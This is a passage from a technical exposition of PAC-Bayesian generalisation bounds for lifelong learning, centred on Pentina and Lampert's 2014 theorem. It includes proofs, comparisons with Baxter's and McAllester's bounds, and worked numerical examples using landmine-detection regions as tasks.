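# PAC-Bayesian bounds for lifelong learning: from average loss on observed tasks to expected loss on future tasks

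## The problem of guaranteeing performance on tasks not yet seen

Lifelong learning systems train on many tasks and apply what they learn to later ones. A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem that limits a trained predictor's expected loss on new data, using quantities computable from the training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayesian" refers to the prior and posterior distributions in the theorem. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2014) proves such a bound for lifelong learning. It limits the expected loss on a future task to the average training loss on the observed tasks, plus penalties for how much the system had to learn.

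### A detector for the next region

One of the datasets in that paper concerns landmines. It has 14,820 data points, each with nine features extracted from radar images and a label, landmine or clutter. The points come from 29 geographical regions, and Pentina and Lampert treat each region as a separate classification task. To simulate future tasks, they set aside nine regions, learned from some or all of the other twenty, and then measured performance on the nine. They repeated this 100 times.

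Suppose a clearance team moves to a thirtieth region. It will label a few points there and train a detector on them, using what the earlier regions had in common. The problem is to predict, from only the regions already surveyed, how well that detector will work.

A *task* is a data distribution together with a training set sampled from it. In the landmine data, the distribution is whatever process generates radar readings and labels in one region. There are *n* observed tasks with *m* examples each; the landmine regions average about 511 examples. The *task environment* is the unknown distribution that generates both observed and future tasks. The *base learner* is a fixed procedure that takes one task's training set and some prior knowledge, and returns a predictor or, more generally, a distribution over predictors.

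The quantity of interest is the *transfer risk*, the expected loss on a new task after the base learner has trained on that task's data using the transferred prior knowledge. The learner cannot compute this risk because it averages over tasks and data not yet observed. The *empirical multi-task risk*, which is the average training loss over the observed tasks, is easy to compute but likely to be too optimistic, because it is based on a limited number of tasks and limited data from each.

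Lifelong learning differs in its goal from several similar problems. In multi-task learning, the system has to do well on the 29 regions it already has. In domain adaptation, it has to do well on one particular new region, from which it already has data, mostly without labels. In continual learning, it has to train on regions one after another without losing accuracy on the earlier ones, but a detector that forgot nothing could still fail in the thirtieth region. In lifelong learning, the system must settle on its prior knowledge before any data from the new region exist, which is why Pentina and Lampert call this setting strictly harder than multi-task learning or domain adaptation.

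The terminology is inconsistent. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, list "learning to learn", "lifelong learning", "meta-learning" and "bias learning" as names for the same setting, but note that many authors reserve "lifelong learning" for tasks that arrive in sequence. Pentina and Lampert use the term for a system that has all its observed tasks available at once, so their mathematical problem is the one Amit and Meir call meta-learning.

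### Baxter's environment and what his bounds gave

The theory has to assume some link between old and new regions, because no guarantee is possible without one. If an adversary chose the thirtieth region after the team had fixed its prior knowledge, they could choose one where every useful radar signature means the opposite of what it meant before. More data from the first 29 regions would not help.

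The usual assumption, which goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000), is that observed and future tasks are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Examples within a task are usually assumed to be drawn in the same way. The guarantee still holds if the tasks are unrelated, but the loss it guarantees will be high. Real tasks often violate the assumption, and a later section covers that case.

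Baxter's learner chooses a *hypothesis space*, meaning a set of allowed predictors, from a family of such spaces. His running example is handwriting. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts helps with every character, so a space built on it suits the whole environment. Baxter scores a space *H* by the loss of the best predictor in it on each task, averaged over the environment:

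$$\mathrm{er}_{\mathrm{env}}(H)=\mathbf{E}_{t}\,\inf_{h\in H}\mathrm{er}_t(h).$$

The main theorem states that, given enough tasks and enough examples of each, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every space in the family satisfies

$$\mathrm{er}_{\mathrm{env}}(H)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H)$ is the average of the lowest training losses that *H* allows on the observed tasks.

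In every bound of this kind, the phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" refers to the random draw of the data. If we repeated the entire collection many times, with new tasks and new data points each time, a bound with $\delta=0.05$ would fail in at most one repetition in twenty. We can't tell from a single collection whether the bound failed. The bound also limits only the average loss over the environment, so individual tasks can have a higher loss. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of such tasks. If the average best achievable loss is at most 0.05, then at most a tenth of tasks can have a best achievable loss of 0.5 or more.

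How many tasks are enough? The theorem asks for

$$n\ge\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8C}{\delta},$$

where *C*, the capacity, measures the size of the whole family. It is the number of reference points needed to have one close to every space in the family, counted for whichever environment makes that number largest. Take the easiest case, $C=1$, where there is nothing to choose between. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the condition comes to about 130,000 tasks. Turned round, 29 regions would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 6.7, on a loss that cannot exceed 1. A bound like that is called *vacuous*: it is true, and it rules nothing out.

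The growth rates are more informative than the constants. For neural-network features, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task grows like $k+W/n$, where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of features and *W* the number of adjustable weights that compute them. If $k=50$ and $W=100{,}000$, then, ignoring constants, a single task needs about 100,050 examples, while a thousand tasks need about 150 each. This was the first rigorous account of why sharing features across tasks helps. For one class of networks with yes-or-no outputs, Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound.

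The bound on the number of tasks is much worse. It is proportional to *W*, but Baxter could not show that so many tasks are necessary, and he had evidence that they are not. In earlier experiments, features with several hundred thousand parameters, trained on only 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters not used in training.

Part of the looseness lies in what the penalty measures. The capacity is a worst case over all environments and covers the entire family, so $\varepsilon$ is the same for every space in it. Two representations with equal training loss get identical guarantees, even if one of them makes each new task nearly trivial and the other leaves most of the work to do. (A companion theorem, on the examples that a new task requires, does depend on the size of the chosen space, but it too is a worst case over data distributions.)

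Baxter's bound also leaves out the learning algorithm. Baxter scores a space by its best predictor, whether or not any procedure would find it, and excludes tricks such as early stopping in a footnote. Pentina and Lampert say the main advantage of their bound over Baxter's is that its value depends on the data representation and on the algorithm that solves the tasks. Although the penalty in Baxter's inequality does not vary with the representation, the training loss does.

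### PAC-Bayes for a single task

PAC-Bayesian theory gets a penalty that varies with what the learner did. The place to see how is a single task, starting from a detector *h* that someone wrote down before collecting any data. With *m* labelled points and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{er}(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

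For 100 points and $\delta=0.05$ the square root is 0.12.

In practice, though, people use the data to pick the best of *M* candidate detectors, and the more candidates there are, the more likely one is to look good by luck. Adding up their *M* chances of failure changes the $\log(1/\delta)$ in the bound to $\log(M/\delta)$. In an example from *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021), 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best training error of 0.26 give a respectable guarantee that the error on new data is below 0.322.

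His other example is a small neural network with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units, and weights that are all +1 or −1. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula gives a bound of about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from his formula, but both numbers are vacuous.) With a million images, the bound would be about 0.59, which is not vacuous by the strict definition but is still worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing on a balanced two-class problem.

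Counting treats all candidates alike. PAC-Bayes instead compares two probability distributions over predictors. The *prior* *P* is fixed before the data arrive, and the *posterior* *Q* is any distribution the learner chooses afterwards. Amit and Meir point out that Bayes' rule need not connect the two, so the terms mislead people used to Bayesian statistics. A *Gibbs predictor* samples a new predictor from *Q* for each input and uses its answer. Its expected loss $\mathrm{er}(Q)$ and training loss $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(Q)$ are averages over the predictors in *Q*.

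The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbf{E}_{h\sim Q}\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The KL divergence of *Q* from *P* is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If *P* spreads its weight evenly over *M* predictors and *Q* puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\log M$, so the old counting argument is a special case. If *Q* gives weight to predictors that *P* excludes, the divergence is infinite.

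Gaussians make it concrete. A linear landmine detector has ten weights, one for each feature and one for a constant term. Let *P* be a Gaussian over weight vectors with mean $w_P$ and *Q* a Gaussian with mean $w_Q$, both with variance 1 in every direction. Then

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\|w_Q-w_P\|^2.$$

If the good weights for a region lie at distance 8 from the centre of the prior, the divergence is 32 nats, and at distance 1 it is half a nat. The divergence is also larger when *Q* is more concentrated. Narrowing *Q* to a standard deviation of 0.1 in all ten directions, with *P* unchanged, adds about 18 nats wherever the centres lie.

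The early theorems had a practical motive. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, wanted a way to put informed guesses into a prior and still have a guarantee that holds when the guesses are wrong. The bound that later work on lifelong learning builds on is usually credited to a companion paper, McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999). In the form that Pentina and Lampert quote, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, for all posteriors *Q* at once,

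$$\mathrm{er}(Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac1\delta+\log m+2}{2m-1}}.$$

The small constants differ between textbooks. Unlike bounds in the older theory, this bound does not depend on the size of the hypothesis class, a difference that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also stresses. With 100 labelled points and $\delta=0.05$, the detector at distance 8 has a penalty of 0.46 and the one at distance 1 has a penalty of 0.23. A posterior equal to the prior would still have a penalty of 0.22, so with this little data a good prior can remove at most about half of the penalty.

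### Why the prior has to come first

The words "for all posteriors at once" make the bound useful. The learner may look at the data, try any number of posteriors and keep the one with the smallest right-hand side, and the guarantee still covers it. The prior has no such freedom, and the proof shows why. It is shortest for a close relative of McAllester's bound due to the statistician Olivier Catoni, which Alquier derives in four steps:

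1. Fix one predictor *h* and write $\Delta(h)=\mathrm{er}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(h)$ for the amount by which its training loss flatters it. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any $\lambda>0$, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}$ over training sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8m}$.
2. Average over *h* drawn from *P*. Since *P* does not depend on the training set, the two averages can change places, and $\mathbf{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}$ also averages at most $e^{\lambda^2/8m}$ over training sets.
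3. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan gives, for every *Q* whatsoever, $\lambda\,\mathbf{E}_{h\sim Q}\Delta(h)\le KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\mathbf{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}$.
4. By Markov's inequality, the expectation on the right exceeds its average by a factor of $1/\delta$ or more with probability at most $\delta$.

Together these give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all *Q*,

$$\mathrm{er}(Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8m}+\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda}.$$

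The posterior *Q* first appears in step 3. By then, the only remaining step that involves probability over training sets is Markov's inequality, which does not involve *Q*. The prior *P* appears in step 2, where the exchange of averages fails if *P* depends on the data.

A lookup table that stores the labels of 100 training points and answers "clutter" to everything else has zero training loss, but with balanced classes its true loss is about one half. If the prior is chosen after seeing the training data, both the prior and the posterior can put all their weight on this table. The divergence is then zero, and McAllester's formula gives a bound of 0.22, far below the true loss.

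Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the training losses are distributed under the prior. A good guarantee needs a prior with enough weight on predictors that do well, and this matters more than how well predictors do on average under the prior.

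They give an example with 500 data points and Catoni's bound. A prior split evenly between a perfect classifier and one that is wrong half the time has an average loss of 0.25 and gives a guarantee of 0.062. A prior entirely on a single classifier with loss 0.1 has a lower average loss but gives a weaker guarantee of 0.155. The learner can shift the even split toward the perfect classifier with a KL divergence of at most $\log 2$ nats, but if the prior is entirely on one classifier, it cannot put weight on any other.

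For a single task, one can legitimately tune the prior by splitting the data, using one part to build the prior and the other to compute the bound. This method gives the tightest certificates for neural networks. Alquier reports one of 0.0279 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for a network with a test error of about 0.02. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that such certificates are close to those obtained by training on the first part alone and using the second as an ordinary test set, and they call the method "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". This criticism seems fair when the posterior stays close to the prior.

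Splitting the data is not possible in the lifelong setting, because the prior has to be ready before region thirty has produced any data. The team does have data from 29 other regions, and because these are independent of region thirty's data, a prior built from them is valid for region thirty. McAllester's bound will apply there once the new data arrive. But the team has to choose a prior before then, and at that point the bound gives no guarantee about which prior will work well in regions the team has not visited.

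Pentina and Lampert's answer is to treat the prior itself as something random that the system learns, with its own distribution before and after the observed tasks. Script letters mark this upper level: $\mathcal{P}$ is the *hyperprior*, a distribution over priors fixed before any task, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *hyperposterior*, chosen after the *n* observed tasks. Plain *P* and *Q* remain distributions over predictors. (In Baxter's paper the same letters stand for a task and for the environment, which trips up anyone who reads the two side by side.)

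Write $Q_i(S_i,P)$ for the posterior that the base learner returns from the training set $S_i$ and the prior *P*. The transfer risk and the empirical multi-task risk are then

$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal{Q})=\mathbf{E}_{(t,S_t)}\,\mathbf{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,\mathrm{er}\big(Q_t(S_t,P)\big),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}\big(Q_i(S_i,P)\big).$$

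The left-hand formula averages over a new task *t* and an unobserved training set $S_t$, while the right-hand one uses only the *n* observed training sets. A bound for lifelong learning must limit the difference between them for every hyperposterior at once.

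## How the 2014 bound links observed tasks to future tasks

The 2014 bound links the average training loss on the observed tasks to the expected loss on a future task through a third quantity, the *true multi-task risk*. To measure it, the clearance team would return to the regions it has surveyed, collect fresh radar readings, and test each region's detector on them. The detectors will probably do worse on the fresh readings than on their training data, and detectors for new regions may do even worse. Pentina and Lampert bound these two gaps separately and add the two bounds.

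### Choosing a distribution over priors

McAllester's bound holds only for a prior fixed in advance. If we average the bound over the observed tasks and pick the prior that makes the average smallest, that prior has no guarantee. Catoni derived a formula for the best possible prior, but Pentina and Lampert point out that computing it generally requires full knowledge of the data distribution.

Their hyperprior and hyperposterior instead apply PAC-Bayesian reasoning one level up, with whole tasks in place of examples and priors in place of predictors:

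| | Within one task | Across the environment |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | a labelled example | a task with its training set |
| The options | predictors *h* | priors *P* |
| Loss of an option on one observation | the loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ | the expected loss of the posterior that the base learner returns from *P* and the training set |
| Fixed in advance | the prior *P* | the hyperprior $\mathcal{P}$ |
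| Chosen afterwards | the posterior *Q* | the hyperposterior $\mathcal{Q}$ |

The analogy is imperfect in the third row because a learner can compute a predictor's loss on a labelled example but not a prior's loss on a task. The prior's loss is an expectation over new data from the task, and the learner has only the training set, so the proof needs a second half.

The divergence works as it does for predictors. A hyperposterior with all its weight on one of 148 equally weighted candidate priors has a divergence of $\log 148$, or about 5 nats. If the candidates form a continuous family, such as Gaussians whose centre can lie anywhere, putting all the weight on a single prior makes the divergence infinite, so the learner has to spread the weight around the prior it would otherwise choose.

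### The theorem

Let the training sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$ have $m_1,\dots,m_n$ examples, and let $\bar m$ be the harmonic mean of these sizes, which is just *m* when they are all equal. The loss lies between 0 and 1. The base learner is deterministic, so the same training set and prior always give the same posterior. Theorem 1 of Pentina and Lampert states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hyperposterior $\mathcal{Q}$ satisfies

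$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal{Q})\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})&+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\frac18+\log\frac2\delta\Big)\\&+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\bar m}}KL\big((\mathcal{Q},Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal{P},P^n)\big)+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big(\frac18+\frac1n\log\frac2\delta\Big).\end{aligned}$$

Everything after the training loss on the first line is the *environment term*, the penalty for having seen only *n* tasks. The second line is the *task term*, the penalty for having seen only finitely many examples of each task.

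The task term compares two ways of sampling a prior together with *n* predictors. To sample from $(\mathcal{Q},Q^n)$, draw one prior *P* from the hyperposterior and then, for each observed task, draw a predictor from the posterior $Q_i(S_i,P)$. To sample from $(\mathcal{P},P^n)$, draw one prior from the hyperprior and then draw all *n* predictors from that prior, ignoring the data. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is a sum with one part for the prior and one for each predictor, so the divergence is a sum too:

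$$KL\big((\mathcal{Q},Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal{P},P^n)\big)=KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,KL\big(Q_i(S_i,P)\,\|\,P\big).$$

Substituting this into the theorem and collecting terms gives the form that later papers usually start from:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal{Q})\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})&+\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big)KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})\\&+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,KL\big(Q_i(S_i,P)\,\|\,P\big)+\mathrm{const}(n,\bar m,\delta).\end{aligned}$$

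The divergence $KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})$ measures how far the observed tasks moved the distribution over priors. Each $KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)$ measures how far the data from task *i* moved that task's posterior away from the shared prior. The constant contains the terms with $\frac18$ and $\log\frac2\delta$, which do not depend on the learner's choices.

The divergence of the hyperposterior $\mathcal{Q}$ appears with two coefficients because the learner fitted $\mathcal{Q}$ to both the observed tasks and the examples within them. Fitting to the tasks gives the coefficient $1/\sqrt n$, and fitting to the examples gives the much smaller $1/(n\sqrt{\bar m})$.

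The right-hand side depends only on observed data and the learner's own choices. The learner can search for the hyperposterior that minimizes it, and the bound still holds, as it does for posteriors in McAllester's bound.

### One lemma for both gaps

Both halves of the proof use the same lemma, which extends the four-step argument for Catoni's single-task bound to independent observations that may have different distributions and ranges.

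Let $X_1,\dots,X_l$ be independent observations and let *f* be whatever the learner has to choose. Write $g_k(f,X_k)$ for the loss of *f* on observation *k*, which lies between $a_k$ and $b_k$, and $\xi_k(f)$ for its mean over draws of $X_k$. Fix a distribution $\pi$ over *f* and a number $\lambda>0$ before seeing the observations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, every distribution $\rho$ over *f* satisfies

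$$\mathbf{E}_{f\sim\rho}\sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(\xi_k(f)-g_k(f,X_k)\big)\le\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\frac{1}{\delta'}}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{l}(b_k-a_k)^2.$$

The proof runs as before, with *f*, $\pi$ and $\rho$ in place of *h*, *P* and *Q*. The Donsker–Varadhan formula again changes the measure from $\rho$ to the fixed $\pi$, and Markov's inequality again gives the probability $1-\delta'$. Only the use of Hoeffding's lemma is different. The sum on the left, $\Delta(f)$, is the total amount by which the observed losses underestimate the expected losses of *f*. For a fixed *f*, independence, which the proof uses only here, turns the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta(f)}$ over all possible observations into a product of *l* averages, one per observation, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2(b_k-a_k)^2/8}$.

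### From future tasks to observed tasks

To bound the gap between the transfer risk and the true multi-task risk, Pentina and Lampert treat each whole task, together with its training set, as a single observation. The learner's choice *f* is a prior *P*, the fixed distribution $\pi$ is the hyperprior, and $\rho$ is the hyperposterior. The loss of *P* on task *i* is

$$g_i=\frac1n\,\mathrm{er}\big(Q_i(S_i,P)\big),$$

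which lies between 0 and $1/n$. Adding these losses over the observed tasks and averaging over $\mathcal{Q}$ gives the true multi-task risk,

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,\mathrm{er}\big(Q_i(S_i,P)\big).$$

All tasks come from the same environment, so each $g_i$ has the same mean, and the *n* means add up to the expected loss on a new task. The left side of the lemma is therefore $\mathrm{er}(\mathcal{Q})-\widetilde{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})$. The squared ranges add up to $n\cdot 1/n^2=1/n$. With $\lambda=\sqrt n$ and $\delta'=\delta/2$, the lemma becomes

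$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal{Q})\le\widetilde{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\frac18+\log\frac2\delta\Big).$$

This inequality requires the regions to be independent of one another, but readings within a region can be dependent. Even if neighbouring readings in a region resemble each other, the region and its training set together still count as one draw from the environment.

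The assumption that all tasks come from one distribution connects the observed tasks to future ones. The lemma would hold without it, but the means would then give an average over the environments that produced the observed tasks, which could differ from the expected loss on the next task.

### From fresh examples to training examples

For the gap between the true and the empirical multi-task risk, the observations are single labelled examples, pooled from all the tasks. The choice *f* is now a prior together with one predictor per task, $(P,h_1,\dots,h_n)$. The fixed distribution $\pi$ is $(\mathcal{P},P^n)$ and $\rho$ is $(\mathcal{Q},Q^n)$. The loss on example *j* of task *i* is

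$$g_{ij}=\frac{1}{n\,m_i}\,\ell\big(h_i(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big).$$

These losses add up to the empirical multi-task risk and their means add up to the true one.

In the single-task theorem, *P* serves as $\pi$, so it must be fixed before the data are seen. In the pooled version, *P* is one component of *f*, and the lemma allows any distribution over *f*, including one that depends on every example. The learner can therefore use the data to choose the prior, and only the hyperprior must be fixed in advance.

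Each loss $g_{ij}$ has a range of $1/(n m_i)$, so the squared ranges add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{(n\,m_i)^2}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}=\frac{1}{n\,\bar m}.$$

With $\lambda=n\sqrt{\bar m}$ and again $\delta'=\delta/2$, the lemma gives

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal{Q})+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\bar m}}\Big(KL\big((\mathcal{Q},Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal{P},P^n)\big)+\log\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac{1}{8\sqrt{\bar m}}.$$

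This half of the proof requires individual examples to be independent, both within and between regions, given which regions the team surveyed. The examples can have different distributions, as readings from sand and clay will. Pentina (2016), in *Theoretical Foundations of Multi-Task and Lifelong Learning*, reuses this half unchanged for tasks that depend on one another, because examples can be independent given the tasks even when the tasks themselves are dependent.

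Each of the two inequalities fails with probability at most $\delta/2$. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and substituting one into the other gives Theorem 1.

The inequality for pooled examples is enough for a team that will only work in regions it has already surveyed, since it gives a multi-task guarantee without any assumption about future regions. Pentina notes that proofs for lifelong learning typically use the observed tasks as an intermediate step in this way, and often give a multi-task bound as a by-product.

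### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical learner has observed $n=100$ tasks with $m=100$ examples each, and the bound is evaluated at $\delta=0.05$. The learner's hyperposterior has a divergence of 5 nats from the hyperprior. Its task posteriors have an average divergence of 3 nats from the prior, about the same as picking one of 20 equally weighted predictors. The average training loss is 0.02.

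The joint divergence is $5+100\times3=305$ nats and $\log(2/\delta)$ is 3.69. The bound then adds up as follows:

| Part of the bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | | 0.020 |
| Environment term, from the hyperposterior | 5 / 10 | 0.500 |
| Environment term, constants | (0.125 + 3.689) / 10 | 0.381 |
| Task term, from the hyperposterior | 5 / 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Task term, from the task posteriors | 300 / 1,000 | 0.300 |
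| Task term, constants | (0.125 + 0.037) / 10 | 0.016 |
| **Total** | | **1.22** |

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The environment term contributes more to the bound, at 0.88 in total. For the observed tasks alone, the inequality for pooled examples gives 0.34, which is informative. Baxter's theorem does worse on the same number of tasks, with an $\varepsilon$ of 3.6 even when there is only one candidate to choose from.

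Pentina's thesis restates the theorem without the constants of the environment term, although the proof in the appendix includes them. With the theorem as stated there, the example would come to 0.84 and look non-vacuous.

Much of the excess comes from the choice of $\lambda$. When the observations are whole tasks, the lemma's penalty is

$$\frac{KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\log\frac2\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

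With $\lambda=\sqrt n$, the two parts are badly unbalanced in the example, at 0.869 and 0.0125. Fixing $\lambda=5\sqrt n$ in advance would give a smaller penalty for every hyperposterior and every $\delta$, because $\log(2/\delta)$ is always at least 0.69. In the example, this change alone lowers the environment term to 0.24 and the whole bound to 0.58. A later section covers other ways that later papers tightened the bound.

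The constants are a bigger problem with fewer tasks. Pentina and Lampert train on at most twenty landmine regions, and for $n=20$ and $\delta=0.05$ the constants alone contribute 0.85 to the environment term. In their experiments, they minimize the bound, and the constants do not affect which solution minimizes it.

### More tasks or more examples

The two penalties shrink for different reasons. If the divergences and the training loss in the example stay the same while the amount of data changes, the theorem gives these values:

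| Tasks | Examples per task | Environment term | Task term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.88 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| unlimited | 100 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

With unlimited examples from each of 100 tasks, the learner knows exactly how well each posterior does on its own task, and the task term disappears. The environment term stays at 0.88 because the learner still has only 100 tasks from which to predict what the next one will be like. In *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024) explain that their own bound behaves the same way because more data points from known tasks carry no new information about which tasks will appear.

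With unlimited tasks but only 100 examples of each, the learner has full information about the environment, so the environment term disappears. The task term stays because each posterior, whether for an old or a new task, comes from a small training set and may have overfitted it. Seeing more tasks does not make the training loss on any one task a more reliable estimate of its expected loss.

That second limit comes partly from measuring performance on the training data. If the team held back a few readings in every region and scored each detector on those, the average score over enough regions would show how much the detectors overfit, even with very few readings per region. Zakerinia and colleagues mention a bound by Nguyen and colleagues that uses both training and validation data, but it assumes priors that are fixed in advance rather than learned.

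With 100 examples per task, the bound in this example falls below 1 at about 180 tasks and below 0.5 at about 2,800. These figures also assume that the divergences stay constant. In practice they tend to grow with the number of examples per task, because a base learner with more data can usually use a narrower posterior, which lies further from the prior. For the landmine detector, which has ten weights, shrinking the posterior's standard deviation like $1/\sqrt m$ makes the divergence grow roughly like $5\log m$. This is slower than $\sqrt m$, so the task term still goes to zero, but more slowly than the table suggests.

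### Unequal training sets

Real tasks rarely come with equal amounts of data, and the theorem deals with this through the harmonic mean

$$\bar m=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The empirical multi-task risk weights every task equally, so an example in a small training set affects the average more than an example in a large one. Small training sets therefore account for most of the sum of squared ranges in the proof and lower the harmonic mean.

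The effect can be large. Suppose half of the 100 tasks in the example have 190 examples each and the other half have 10 each. The ordinary average is still 100, but the harmonic mean is 19, and the task term rises from 0.32 to 0.74.

The theorem also applies the same coefficient, $1/(n\sqrt{\bar m})$, to every task's divergence. A divergence of 3 nats therefore adds the same amount to the bound whether the task has 10 examples or 190. Amit and Meir avoid this by bounding each observed task separately with its own sample size.

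Whether every task should have equal weight depends on the application. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) distinguishes a task-centric from a sample-centric view of performance, and shows that results for training sets of equal size do not carry over directly to sets of unequal size.

The half of the proof that treats whole tasks as observations requires each pair of task and training set to be drawn from the same distribution. When training sets differ in size, that distribution must also generate the number of examples. Amit and Meir make this explicit by letting the environment generate a data distribution and a sample size together.

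### What the theorem promises about a new task

The transfer risk is the expected loss on a new task whose training set is generated in the same way as the earlier ones, with the same distribution of sizes. If the observed regions had about 500 labelled points each and the team labels only 20 in the next one, the theorem therefore does not cover that region.

In their experiments with handwritten digits, Amit and Meir learn a prior from tasks with 60,000 examples each and then test it on new tasks with 2,000. This is sensible because a learned prior is most useful when data are scarce, but the guarantee in their theorem applies to new tasks with 60,000 examples.

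Like Baxter's, this guarantee covers only an average, taken over new tasks, their training sets, priors drawn from the hyperposterior, and predictors drawn from the resulting posterior. Even if unlimited observed tasks brought the bound in the example down to 0.33, by Markov's inequality up to two thirds of future tasks could still have an expected loss of 0.5 or more.

The average over predictors is easier to remove. Most people want one fixed classifier, not a new one drawn at random for every input. For losses that count errors in a two-class problem, Pentina gives the standard argument that a majority vote over the posterior is wrong on an input only if at least half of the posterior's weight is wrong there, so the vote errs at most twice as often as the random predictor. Using the vote therefore doubles a bound that is already loose.

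To get a guarantee for one region, the team has to wait for data from that region and then use McAllester's bound with a prior drawn from the hyperposterior. If the new region has 100 examples, a training loss of 0.02 and a divergence of 3 nats between posterior and prior, the bound on its expected loss at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.27.

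## What the divergence terms say about transferred information

A new region is easier to learn when the transferred prior is already close to a good detector for it. The 2014 bound accounts for this with two kinds of divergence. $KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})$ covers what the system learned about the environment as a whole, and each $KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)$ covers what the data from task *i* still had to add. Pentina and Lampert write that one can read their bound as a "quality measure of the transferred information". The divergences measure information in a precise sense, but a narrower one than this phrase suggests.

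### Where the split comes from

The joint divergence in the task term splits into these two kinds by the chain rule for KL divergence. Writing $Q_i$ for the posterior $Q_i(S_i,P)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two joint densities is

$$\log\frac{\mathcal{Q}(P)}{\mathcal{P}(P)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{Q_i(h_i)}{P(h_i)}.$$

The joint divergence is the average of this sum over draws from the learned distributions. The leading term does not depend on the predictors, so it averages to $KL(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})$. For a fixed *P*, averaging the term for task *i* over $h_i$ gives $KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)$, which is then averaged over *P*.

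The hyperposterior's divergence appears only once in the bound because all *n* tasks share a single draw of *P*. Below, its nats are called *shared* and the nats of the individual tasks are called *private*.

### Writing the common part once

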